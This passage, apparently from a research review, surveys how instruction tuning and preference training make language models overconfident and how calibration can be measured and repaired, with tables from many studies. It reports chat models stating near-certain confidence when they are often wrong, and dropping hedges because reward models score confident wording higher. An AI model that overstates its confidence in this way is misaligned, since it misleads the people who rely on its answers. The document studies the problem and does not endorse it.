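| Trivia | 86.4 | 87.3 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 92.8 | 98.7 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 60.6 | 85.3 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python | 68.7 | 88.1 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 62.4 | 75.2 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

When trained only on trivia, the estimate separated questions the model would get right from those it would get wrong even better on arithmetic than on trivia. But its probabilities on arithmetic were inaccurate, with a Brier score more than four times that of the version trained on all four tasks. On LAMBADA, almost all the estimates were low, and the Brier score was worse than the 0.25 that a constant estimate of 50% would get. On new tasks, the estimates mostly erred by being too low.

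Training on more tasks did not fully solve the problem. On GSM8K, which neither version had trained on, calibration improved, but the error changed from underconfidence to overconfidence. Larger models transferred better, both in ranking questions and in calibration.

The loss argument helps explain why the added estimate behaves differently from the base models' own answer probabilities. Those probabilities come from training on an enormous range of text, whereas the added estimate was scaled using trivia questions. Python and arithmetic are therefore a distribution shift for the estimate, even if the base model was trained on plenty of both.

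The estimate did respond sensibly to some changes that were not in its training data. For an obscure question about a state's rodeo hall of fame, it rose from 18% to 78% when the researchers put the relevant Wikipedia article before the question. On GSM8K problems, it generally rose as they revealed more of a correct solution, although misleading hints made it somewhat less accurate.

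## What instruction tuning and preference training do to confidence

Post-training usually has two stages. Instruction tuning fine-tunes the base model on example requests and replies, and preference training then makes it more likely to give the kinds of replies that people or other models judged better. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed early on that post-training can harm calibration. On a subset of MMLU, the base model's confidence generally matched its accuracy, and post-training significantly reduced that match. The report compared only the base model with the finished one, so it could not show which stage caused this.

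### How preference training sharpens probabilities

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect pairs of replies to the same prompt and ask people which is better. They then train a reward model R to give the chosen reply $y_c$ a higher score than the rejected reply $y_r$, by minimising

$$-\log \sigma\bigl(R(y_c) - R(y_r)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

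The value of σ is the predicted probability that a person would prefer the chosen reply. A reward gap of 1 corresponds to 73%.

Next, the developers train the language model to earn high rewards, often with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). A penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the starting model's probability for a reply and $\pi(y)$ is the new one, the training tries to maximise

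$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left[R(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right],$$

where β sets the strength of the penalty. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one reply to another gains nothing, so $R(y) - \beta\log(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y))$ must be the same for every reply. It follows that

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_0(y')\,e^{R(y')/\beta}}.$$

DPO has no separate reward model, but the same relation holds. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives DPO's implicit reward as β times the logarithm of $\pi(y)/\pi_0(y)$.

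Suppose a base model gives two answers probabilities of 70% and 30%, the reward for the 70% answer is higher by 1, and β is 0.5. Training multiplies the odds by $e^2$, or about 7.4, which raises the first answer to 94.5%. If the reward gap reflects tone or length, the model has learned nothing about which answer is true. Over many such questions, it would still be right 70% of the time, so it would be overconfident by 24.5 percentage points.

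Sharpening doesn't have to cause overconfidence. If the reward always favoured the correct answer by the same gap, the model would give that answer a probability of 94.5% on the questions where it was already the more likely one and 76% on the others. The model would always be right but have an average confidence of 89%, making it underconfident. How much sharpening harms calibration depends on how closely the rewards track correctness. The formula describes the optimum of the training objective, and a real run may stop well short of it.

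### Preference collapse

*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* attributes the overconfidence to preference collapse, in which a model favours the preferred reply more strongly than people do. For example, if the starting model considers two replies equally likely and their rewards differ by 1, people would prefer the higher-reward reply 73% of the time. Under the formula, the trained model would also choose it 73% of the time with β = 1, but 88% of the time with β = 0.5.

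According to the paper, the habit carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts most of its probability on one letter whether or not it is right. The evidence for this is indirect. Four preference-trained models had ECEs of 14% to 20% on a mixture of three question sets, but the researchers had picked those models partly because they were poorly calibrated. The official chat version of Llama 3.1 8B was reasonably well calibrated in their tests. A more direct test would vary β or the reward gap and measure the effect on lettered answers.

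### Reward models that favour confident replies

Leng and colleagues found a different problem with the confidence a model states in words or numbers. They took replies from a standard test of reward models and added a random confidence score to each, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). The reward models consistently gave a higher reward to a reply with a high confidence score than to the same reply with a low one, even when people had rejected that reply.

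To see what this does to a language model, they trained an instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B in four ways and asked each resulting model to state its confidence from 0 to 10 on CommonsenseQA. The last column gives estimates of the mean stated confidence.

| Training | Accuracy (%) | ECE (%) | Accuracy + ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning only | 71.8 | 20.8 | 92.6 |
| Ordinary PPO | 76.4 | 17.3 | 93.7 |
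| PPO with some prompts asking for confidence | 77.5 | 22.2 | 99.7 |
| The same prompts with a corrected reward model | 77.1 | 12.1 | 89.1 |
| Rewards adjusted for stated confidence | 77.0 | 4.6 | 81.6 |

When a quarter of the single-turn prompts asked for confidence, training with the ordinary reward model produced near-certain stated confidence on everything. With a reward model retrained to score high confidence favorably only on good replies, ECE almost halved. Both runs used the same prompts, so this is good evidence that the bias in the reward model causes overconfidence.

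The adjustment in the last row needs no new reward model. It scores the reply without its confidence statement, compares that score $\hat r$ with a running average $\bar r$, and sets the reward to

$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5),$$

where s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. A reply that scores 1 above average gains another 1 if the model stated full confidence, and a reply that scores 1 below average loses another 1.

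On Llama 3, ordinary PPO lowered ECE in nine of twelve comparisons, so it did less harm than Leng and colleagues suggest when they write that it worsened calibration. The largest drop, from 43.7% to 25.7%, was on GSM8K with step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy there rose from 54.8% to 73.9%, while stated confidence was about 99% before and after. Instruction tuning had already left it almost no room to rise. On Mistral, PPO changed ECE by at most 1.4 points on GSM8K, SciQ and CommonsenseQA.

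Reward models also give lower scores to hedging in ordinary prose. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports average scores from a reward model by the open project OpenAssistant: 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for statements with added confident phrases, and −1.86 for hedged ones. These scores reward leaving out doubt more than adding emphasis. With β = 1, the gap between plain and hedged wording would multiply the odds of the plain version by about 360. People in the same study relied on plain statements 86% of the time and on hedged ones less than 10%, so a model that drops its hedges may mislead them even if its probabilities are unchanged.

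### Six base models and their chat versions

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) is the most complete comparison of base and chat models. Earlier studies had tested chat models only in the chat format, which marks off the user's turns from the model's, so it was unclear whether the training or the format caused the overconfidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested each chat model on MMLU with and without its chat template, and compared it with its base model. They measured confidence from the probabilities of the answer letters. They use "instruction tuning" to mean all of post-training.

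| Model | Accuracy: base → chat → chat with template (%) | ECE: base → chat → chat with template (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 62.8 → 68.8 → 69.1 | 6.6 → 11.8 → 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 74.0 → 78.6 → 79.3 | 5.7 → 8.0 → 10.9 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 67.7 → 69.8 → 73.0 | 4.3 → 24.0 → 24.2 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 81.4 → 82.1 → 83.2 | 4.0 → 11.3 → 13.7 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 49.5 → 57.0 → 58.1 | 6.2 → 38.4 → 42.1 |
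| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 73.0 → 74.4 → 74.5 | 10.3 → 22.3 → 24.5 |

Post-training raised ECE by an average of 13.1 points, and the template added another 2.7. The Brier score also got worse in all six families and sizes, even though it rewards accuracy and accuracy had improved.

MMLU has been public since 2020 and is among the most widely used benchmarks. The base and chat models answered the same questions, so these results show damage from post-training, not from distribution shift.

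The small differences between base models mean little. Most of the accuracies are multiples of 1/285, which suggests the test used only five questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. With so few questions, even a perfectly calibrated model would show an ECE of roughly 4% to 6%, but noise can't explain increases of 10 or 30 points.

Within each family, the larger chat model had the lower ECE, but only because it was more accurate. Adding accuracy and ECE puts mean confidence at about 97% for both sizes of Qwen3, and at 99% to 100% for both sizes of Gemma 3. The larger Llama was actually more confident than the smaller one, at about 90% against 86%. (The paper describes its ECE as covering all four options. At 58% accuracy, however, a model that was always certain would have a four-option ECE of only 21%, so the 42.1% for Gemma appears to cover the chosen answer alone.)

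The damage to calibration varied more between model families than between model sizes. The smaller Gemma model had a mean confidence of at most 56% as a base model and close to 100% as a chat model, while its accuracy rose by only 9 percentage points. Llama 3.1's calibration worsened much less. The companies' training methods differ in too many ways for the comparison to show which part of the training matters.

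### More confidence in its own answers

A user can also ask a chat model to state its confidence. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that stated confidence, combined with temperature scaling, often more than halved ECE for ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 2. Results on newer models are less encouraging. In *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025), Luo, Wang and colleagues asked four chat models for their confidence on MMLU and did not rescale the stated values. For the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, ECE was 25.5% using stated confidence and 23.7% using answer probabilities. For a 34-billion-parameter Yi model, the figures were 27.2% and 16.2%.

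Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested whether a model's confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have given it. For each of the four options in every MMLU question, they placed the option in either the model's own turn or the user's turn, then asked the model how likely it was to be correct. They measured confidence in three ways. The table averages results across the six model families and sizes.

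| Measure of confidence | ECE, base model (%) | ECE, chat model, own answer (%) | ECE, chat model, user's answer (%) | Extra confidence in own answer (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 9.6 | 28.8 | 19.0 | 15.8 |
| Stated percentage | 39.3 | 60.8 | 42.9 | 18.1 |
| Choice of seven phrases, "very low" to "very high" | 34.0 | 50.1 | 24.0 | 26.8 |

The chat models were more confident in an answer when it appeared to be their own. This is the opposite of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats its own earlier answer as evidence that the answer is correct. They found the same pattern on GSM8K, TruthfulQA and a version of MMLU without answer options. GPT-5.2 also showed it, with confidence on MMLU 8 to 22 points higher for its own answers.

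On the multiple-choice questions, the "own" answers were options that the researchers had put in the model's turn, so at least three out of four were not what the model would have chosen. When asking for a percentage or a phrase, they also wrote "your answer" in one case and "the answer" in the other, which could explain some of the difference.

They recommend moving a model's answer into the user's turn before asking the model about it. This lowers ECE, but perhaps only by lowering confidence across the board. A model's confidence in the four options of a question should total 100%. On average, it totaled 198% to 315% when the options appeared as the model's answers and 135% to 243% when they appeared as the user's, depending on the measure. With totals this high, any general cut in confidence would lower ECE. The extra confidence in the model's own turn was also much the same for right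 and wrong answers, so there is little sign that moving the answer helps a model tell them apart. A developer who asks only about the answer the model chose may gain less, because that answer is right far more often than one time in four.

### Which stage does the damage

Zhu and colleagues followed one model, the original 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, through both stages. For instruction tuning, they used equal-sized samples from Alpaca, a set of requests and replies that a GPT model generated from 175 starting tasks, and OpenAssistant, a collection from thousands of volunteers. They trained the model on each, both by changing all the weights and with LoRA, and measured ECE on next-word prediction, facts and MMLU after each of three passes through the data.

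Instruction tuning generally raised ECE, and full fine-tuning on Alpaca raised it most. Training on the volunteers' conversations raised it less. On MMLU, this training improved calibration during the first pass, perhaps because the model was learning to follow the question format, but later passes reversed the gain. With LoRA, the increase in ECE was smaller on all three tasks and barely grew with further passes. Accuracy stayed roughly level throughout, so the changes in ECE came mainly from changes in confidence.

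Zhu and colleagues think Alpaca does more harm because its examples are too alike. They plotted the replies by meaning and found tight clusters in Alpaca and an even spread in the volunteers' data. This fits the idea that fitting a narrow set of examples too closely makes a model overconfident, but they didn't vary diversity on its own. The collections also differ in style and in whether a person or a model wrote the replies.

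They then applied PPO to the model trained on Alpaca, using a reward model trained on GPT-4's rankings. Three passes of this training did not significantly worsen calibration further. This seems to contradict other work. *Just Ask for Calibration* reports that RLHF generally worsened the calibration of Llama-70B's probabilities. Luo and colleagues tested the Allen Institute for AI's successive versions of Llama 3.1 8B on medical exam questions from MedMCQA. ECE was 14.9% after instruction tuning and 25.1% after DPO. DPO was also the step that worsened calibration in the comparison of three Mistral versions.

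The studies disagree partly because they compared different things. A comparison between a base model and a finished chat model, like the one for GPT-4, includes the damage from instruction tuning as well as the effect of preference training. Zhu and colleagues measured only the effect of PPO on a model that instruction tuning on Alpaca had already made overconfident.

The strength of the training probably matters too. The PPO study that found little added harm used LoRA and limited replies to 128 tokens, which may have kept the model near its starting point and so, by the sharpening formula, limited how much it sharpened. Leng and colleagues also found little added harm from PPO, but they measured stated confidence, which was already near its ceiling. The large increases that can be attributed to preference training came from DPO. Testing whether the algorithm itself makes a difference would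 require PPO and DPO runs from the same instruction-tuned model, with equal penalties.

Another kind of reinforcement learning had almost no effect on calibration in Luo and colleagues' test. After DPO, the Allen Institute trained its model with rewards for correct answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. ECE on MedMCQA went from 25.1% to 25.2%, so rewarding correctness in this way didn't undo the earlier damage on medical questions.

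### How much a temperature can repair

Kadavath and colleagues took a model that looked badly calibrated after RLHF and divided its logits by 2.5. This single temperature largely fixed its calibration on three sets of questions. They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort confidence in ways that a temperature can't correct.

The sharpening formula shows when the repair should work. If the reward for an answer is c times the logarithm of its base probability, then

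$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)^{1 + c/\beta},$$

and a temperature of 1 + c/β recovers the base model exactly. For Kadavath and colleagues' temperature of 2.5, c/β would be 1.5. Training would have raised a base probability of 70% to 89%, and the temperature would bring it back to 70%.

If the reward gap is instead the same for every question, no single temperature corrects the model's confidence on all of them. The table again uses a gap of 1 and β = 0.5, with the temperature that exactly corrects the 70% case, about 3.4.

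| Base probability of the favoured answer | After preference training | After temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 90.0% | 65.8% |
| 70% | 94.5% | 70.0% |
| 90% | 98.5% | 77.7% |

If the base model was calibrated and accuracy hasn't changed, the repaired model is 11 points overconfident on the hardest questions and 12 points underconfident on the easiest.

Later results look more like this second case. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* fitted one temperature for each of its four models on a mixture of MMLU, MedMCQA and OpenBookQA, then tested these temperatures on more questions from the mixture and on ARC-Challenge. It also fine-tuned the models with LoRA on 3,000 questions from the mixture.

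| Model | ECE on the mixture (%) | With temperature (%) | With fine-tuning (%) | ECE on ARC-Challenge (%) | With temperature (%) | With fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (Tulu), 8 billion | 19.5 | 11.3 | 2.4 | 12.1 | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| Vicuna, 7 billion | 14.2 | 6.0 | 3.8 | 8.5 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| Olmo 2, 7 billion | 15.6 | 6.7 | 5.4 | 13.3 | 11.6 | 2.3 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 20.1 | 8.0 | 6.5 | 13.2 | 9.9 | 4.2 |

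On the mixture, the temperature removed 42% to 60% of the error. On ARC-Challenge, it removed 74% for Vicuna but only 12% for Olmo 2. Fine-tuning did better in most cases and raised all four models' accuracy on ARC-Challenge by 2 to 9 points. Further training on the right examples can therefore restore calibration that preference training damaged, at least on multiple-choice questions.

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, observe that RLHF shifts confidence unevenly. They train a small addition to the model that predicts a separate temperature for each token, and report improvements of 10% to 50% over earlier methods on three benchmarks. Changing the temperature has less effect on confidence expressed in words. *Relying on the Unreliable* found that models were still more likely to use confident phrases than hedges at the highest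 temperature setting.

Luo and colleagues fit the chat model's temperature without known answers, choosing the one that brings its probabilities closest to the base model's. They use only questions where both models give the same answer. When the answers differ, the base model may give the chat model's answer a probability below chance, which no finite temperature is high enough to match. Including those questions made the chat models underconfident.

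This method cut the ECE of Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters from 23.7% to 8.6%, averaged over the subjects of MMLU. Fitting a temperature on the few labelled questions available for each subject did slightly worse (9.7%). The base model can come from a different company than the model being calibrated. With the base version of Gemma 3, the method reduced GPT-4o's ECE on MedMCQA from 21.2% to 7.0%. It could be useful under distribution shift because it needs only unlabelled examples of the new data, but it depends on the base model still being calibrated on that data.

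## Chat models on unfamiliar questions

Post-training leaves many chat models overconfident even on MMLU, a benchmark that has been public for years. When a chat model is overconfident on an obscure question, the obscurity may therefore not be the cause. To find out whether chat training also makes models worse at handling unfamiliar data, researchers need to compare how much calibration error grows from familiar to unfamiliar questions in the chat model and in its base model.

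### Four measurements from one pair of models

The ideal experiment takes a base model and its chat version, reads their confidence in the same way, and tests both on familiar questions (F) and unfamiliar ones (U). Let o stand for mean confidence minus accuracy, so that a positive value means overconfidence. Two quantities then separate the effects:

$$\text{general overconfidence} = o_{\text{chat}}(F) - o_{\text{base}}(F)$$

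$$\text{extra error} = \bigl[o_{\text{chat}}(U) - o_{\text{chat}}(F)\bigr] - \bigl[o_{\text{base}}(U) - o_{\text{base}}(F)\bigr]$$

The table shows invented results for one base model and two possible chat versions of it.

| Model | Accuracy, F → U (%) | Mean confidence, F → U (%) | Overconfidence, F → U (points) | Extra error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 70 → 40 | 72 → 45 | 2 → 5 | |
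| Chat, steady | 75 → 42 | 87 → 57 | 12 → 15 | 0 |
| Chat, rigid | 75 → 42 | 87 → 80 | 12 → 38 | 23 |

The two chat models appear equally miscalibrated on familiar questions. Subtracting 12 points from each model's confidence would leave the steady model 3 points overconfident on unfamiliar questions and the rigid model 26 points overconfident.

The prompt format has to match too, because Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that the chat template by itself adds to the error. The unfamiliar questions should be private and not selected for being hard for a particular model.

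Developers publish little evidence about whether chat models stay calibrated on unfamiliar questions. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) looked at reports on recent models and found results on dozens of capability and safety benchmarks, but none on calibration.

### The closest comparisons

Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, compared the 7-billion-parameter base and chat versions of Llama 2 on 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. They sampled 12 answers to each question, using either a single wording or several paraphrases, and measured uncertainty by how much the answers varied in meaning. The table shows how often this measure assigned less uncertainty to a right answer than to a wrong one, where chance is 50%.

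| Samples | TriviaQA, base (%) | TriviaQA, chat (%) | Natural Questions, base (%) | Natural Questions, chat (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 from one wording | 87.5 | 79.2 | 77.8 | 68.1 |
| 2 from each of six wordings | 88.1 | 83.6 | 77.9 | 73.1 |

Paraphrasing the questions hardly helped the base model but closed about half of the gap between the base and chat models. The chat model's answers also depended more on wording. With six answers to each of two wordings, wording would account for about 17% of the variation even if it had no effect. On Natural Questions, it accounted for 26% in the base model and 32% in the chat model. Cox and colleagues conclude that post-training may tie a model's answers too closely to the exact words of a question.

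The base model's score fell by 9.7 points from TriviaQA to Natural Questions, and the chat model's fell by 11.1. With six wordings, the scores fell by 10.2 and 10.5 points. Nearly all of the chat model's disadvantage was therefore present on both datasets, as with the steady model above. But these scores measure how well uncertainty ranks answers, not calibration, and Natural Questions is fairly familiar material for a model trained on the web.

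*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* addresses calibration more directly, since it tested base and post-trained models on both TriviaQA and the more obscure SimpleQA with the same sampled measure. However, it mainly compares kinds of model and ways of answering, not how much the error grows from TriviaQA to SimpleQA.

*Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) compares base models with their tuned versions across a change of subject, but measures only accuracy. It counts a problem as solved if any of 20 attempts is right. On MedCalc, a set of clinical calculations, six of eight base models beat their tuned versions when the prompt had no worked examples. The base version of Llama 3 70B solved 51.7% of the problems and the tuned version 44.9%. On GSM8K, with eight worked examples, the base version solved 95.4% and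 the tuned version 91.5%. The two versions generated their attempts by different methods, so the gap isn't purely an effect of tuning. If tuned models do lose more accuracy on unfamiliar tasks, their confidence must also fall further to match their accuracy.

### Humanity's Last Exam

The leaderboard of *Humanity's Last Exam* is the largest collection of results for chat models on very hard questions. Each model gives an answer and its confidence as a percentage. The exam's calibration error squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy, so it is never smaller than the ECE for the same bins, and adding it to accuracy gives an upper limit on mean confidence. The named results below are from February and May 2026 and were unchanged in November.

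| Model | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (%) | Upper limit on mean confidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Pro | 4.4 | 80 | 84 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7 | 83 | 89 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4 | 67 | 91 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6 | 49 | 81 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4 | 46 | 80 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2 | 47 | 83 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3 | 38 | 82 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4 | 51 | 97 |

When the exam came out in early 2025, models had calibration errors above 80% and accuracy below 10%. Newer models do much better, but mostly because they know more. Between GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro, accuracy rose by 13 points and calibration error fell by 11, which is about what would happen if confidence hadn't changed. Claude Opus 4.7 was slightly more accurate than Opus 4.6 but no better calibrated.

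Models can be much less overconfident than this on hard questions. One entry on the November leaderboard was 46.5% accurate, almost the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, but its calibration error was 20%, compared with Gemini's 51%. Another was only 20% accurate and had a calibration error of 34%. Other models with the same accuracy had far larger errors, so the difference must come from how confident the models were.

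Part of the overconfidence may come from excluding questions that leading models could answer from the exam. Some of the exam's listed answers are also wrong. The research organisation FutureHouse estimated that about 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect. Those subjects make up 18% of the exam, so the wrong answers affect at most about one question in twenty, far too few to explain calibration errors of 40 or 50 points.

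The leaderboard also lags behind the best models. Claude Fable 5.2 was 80.2% accurate on HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 of these questions. At that accuracy, even a model that was always 100% confident would have a calibration error of only about 20%, so a low error there will be weaker evidence of good calibration than it would have been in 2025.

### Other unfamiliar questions

OpenAI's original SimpleQA study found that its models stated confidence levels well above their accuracy, though the larger models were better calibrated than the smaller ones. OpenAI also measured confidence by how often a model repeated the same answer. By this measure, o1-preview was well calibrated, since its most frequent answers were right about as often as it repeated them.

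*ConfidenceBench* gives a more favourable picture of recent models. Its 200 questions are private and newly written, and a quarter of them can't be answered without having been there, such as one about the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Strong models stated about 25% confidence on these, the level of a random guess among four options, and were right more often than that. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question. Within each generation, the larger model had the better Brier score, but newer models were not always better than older ones. More reasoning helped a little, with GPT-5's Brier score falling from 0.141 at low effort to about 0.12 at the two higher settings.

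Some chat models can greatly lower their confidence when a question obviously can't be answered. That may be easier than noticing that they can't solve a familiar-looking physics problem. The rating scale also listed 25% as the value for a guess, which could have led the models to choose it.

A model's calibration error can be much larger on one set of questions than on another. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both had a Brier score of 0.103 on ConfidenceBench. The Brier score includes the average squared calibration gap, so the root of that average was at most √0.103, or 32%, for each model. Their calibration errors on Humanity's Last Exam were 46% and 51%. The exam's filtering could account for some of the increase, and neither model has a public base version to compare with.

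Calibration was equally uneven on an unusual proof task. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), models filled gaps in proofs and rated their confidence on a five-point scale. No model was well calibrated overall, but at the top confidence level GPT-5.2 was off by less than 1 percentage point, Claude 4.5 Opus by 5 and Gemini 3.1 by 12, while the worst models' stated confidence was usually off by 70 to 90.

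Newer models still make confident mistakes. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six companies, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on questions whose evidence was buried in other material. When models stated 90% to 100% confidence, they were right far less often than that. Of 167 wrong answers, 120 had a stated confidence above 80% and only 15 had one below 50%. These counts alone are weak evidence of miscalibration, because a well-calibrated model that is usually right would also make most of its mistakes at high confidence.

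### Stated, sampled and token confidence

These results depend on how researchers read a model's confidence. A stated percentage is simply more text, which preference training can push towards certainty. Sampled confidence falls when the model gives different answers on repeated attempts, whatever percentage it would state, but it stays high if the model makes the same mistake every time. Token probabilities come from a single attempt. For a long response, researchers usually average them:

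$$\Bigl(\prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i\Bigr)^{1/n}$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of the i-th of n tokens. This describes how predictable the text was, token by token, and nothing guarantees that it matches the chance of a right answer.

According to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that stated confidence is more reliable than output probabilities after RLHF. Results for reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, are the opposite. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* tested nine reasoning models, with up to 14 billion parameters, on two sets of mathematics problems and three sets of science and general questions. The last column shows how often a right answer got higher confidence than a wrong one.

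| Confidence | ECE, mathematics (%) | ECE, other questions (%) | Ranking rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens, whole response | 10.2 | 29.3 | 65.5 |
| Tokens, final answer only | 14.7 | 44.5 | 62.2 |
| Stated | 13.5 | 40.1 | 63.5 |
| Sampled, 100 attempts | 3.7 | 14.4 | 83.6 |

Stated confidence did badly even though Zollo and colleagues had picked the best of ten prompts for eliciting it. The probability of the final answer did even worse, probably because the reasoning before it had already determined the answer.

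The models averaged about 84% accuracy on the mathematics and 50% on the other questions. If each measure was overconfident in every bin, stated confidence fell only from about 98% to 90%, the whole-response token measure from 95% to 79%, and sampled confidence from 88% to 64%. Sampled confidence therefore followed accuracy best, though it still fell too little. Three of the nine models took only the mathematics tests, so the two averages aren't perfectly comparable. The change of task also isn't a clean test of unfamiliarity, but the results suggest that stated confidence would be the first to fail when accuracy drops.

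Sampling costs a lot, though, since every question needs many full attempts.

### Corrections fitted on other data

Zollo and colleagues also tested a substitute that doesn't require knowing the right answers. For each practice question they drew two answers and checked whether they agreed, then used the results to correct the model's confidence in single answers. One version corrects token probabilities, and another first trains a small classifier on the model's internal state. The table compares corrections fitted on the test's own question set with corrections fitted on a different one.

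| Confidence | ECE, mathematics: same set → other set (%) | ECE, other questions: same set → other set (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens, uncorrected | 10.2 → 10.1 | 29.3 → 29.0 |
| Stated, uncorrected | 13.5 → 13.5 | 40.1 → 39.8 |
| Sampled, uncorrected | 3.7 → 3.5 | 14.4 → 14.1 |
| Tokens, corrected | 4.5 → 14.0 | 9.4 → 18.0 |
| Trained classifier, corrected | 4.6 → 9.5 | 11.9 → 15.7 |

The uncorrected rows barely change because they don't depend on the practice questions. They show the models' original overconfidence. The increase in the corrected rows is a separate error that appears only when the correction is applied to data it wasn't fitted on. The corrections still helped on general and science questions, but the token correction did not help when transferred between the two mathematics sets.

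A change of language was easier to correct for. When fitted on one group of languages and tested on another, the correction cut the ECE of token probabilities from 13.5% to 8.1%, and the classifier version reached 7.6%. Both groups' problems came from the same multilingual set, so only the language changed.

Taking confidence from the base model also avoids the need for labels, and *BaseCal* (2026) tests how well one such method transfers between question sets. This approach may not suit reasoning models. Zollo and colleagues used the base versions of five Qwen3 models to estimate how probable the reasoning models' answers were. On GSM8K, the reasoning models were right 91% of the time on average, but the root-mean-square calibration error was 81%, so the base models must have been drastically underconfident. Including the chains of thought reduced the error to 40%, though such long reasoning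 is itself unfamiliar text to a base model.

### Training calibration into the model

A correction applied afterwards leaves the model as it is. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, instead fine-tune it, in the hope that better calibration will then hold on any data. Their method, CALM, works on two levels. The lower level trains the model on correct answers as usual, but with an adjustable scale and offset for the logit of every token. The upper level picks those adjustments to make the model's probabilities on held-out questions as spread out as possible, by maximising the entropy

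$$H = -\sum_{c} p_c \log p_c .$$

This pushes confidence down, while the lower level keeps the model from forgetting the answers.

The models are the four preference-trained models from *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*. The test mixed multiple-choice questions from MMLU and three other sets. In the table, "matched" means the training or fitting used questions from the same mixture, and "shifted" means it used Alpaca, the collection of general requests and replies.

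| Model | ECE, uncorrected (%) | Temperature scaling, matched → shifted (%) | CALM, matched → shifted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (Tulu), 8 billion | 17.8 | 2.2 → 25.1 | 17.5 → 10.5 |
| Vicuna, 7 billion | 5.8 | 2.9 → 9.5 | 3.8 → 3.8 |
| Olmo 2, 7 billion | 11.2 | 5.9 → 6.1 | 8.6 → 8.8 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 33.5 | 5.6 → 27.4 | 25.3 → 8.2 |

A temperature fitted on Alpaca left Llama and Vicuna worse calibrated than no correction. Training with CALM on Alpaca lowered ECE on all four models, and for Llama and Mistral it lowered ECE more than training on matched questions did. This suggests that CALM mostly lowers confidence rather than teaching a model what it knows. Mistral's mean confidence fell from about 93% to about 60%, and its accuracy fell from 59.8% to 51.6%. Results for Llama and Mistral varied noticeably between training runs.

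CALM's ranking against its rivals also calls for caution because one rival, calibration-aware fine-tuning, did much worse in Jin and colleagues' matched test than in the earlier study. In the earlier study, it reduced these same models' calibration error to between 2.4% and 6.5% on a similar mixture. In the matched test, it left all four at about 24%.

The free-form test isolates the change of subject better because the answer format stays the same. Jin and colleagues trained on PopQA, a set of factual questions, and tested on TriviaQA, using sampled confidence. CALM lowered the average calibration error from 8.5% to 6.7%, with almost no change for Llama and Olmo 2. Before correction, the models' errors were only 5% to 14%. Mistral's ECE was 7.4%, compared with 33.5% on the multiple-choice questions. The questions also differ between the two tests, but much of a model's apparent miscalibration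 may come from the probabilities it assigns to lettered options.

Reinforcement learning can reward calibration directly. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence q with its answer and subtract a Brier penalty from the usual reward. With a = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$a - (q - a)^2 .$$

If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q, the expected reward is $p^2 - (q - p)^2$. The model does best by choosing the answer with the highest p and stating q = p, so it can't raise its reward by giving a wrong answer with honest low confidence. Damani and colleagues report better calibration on both the training tasks and new tasks. However, the incentive applies only during training, so experiments have to establish each time whether the improvement carries over to new tasks.

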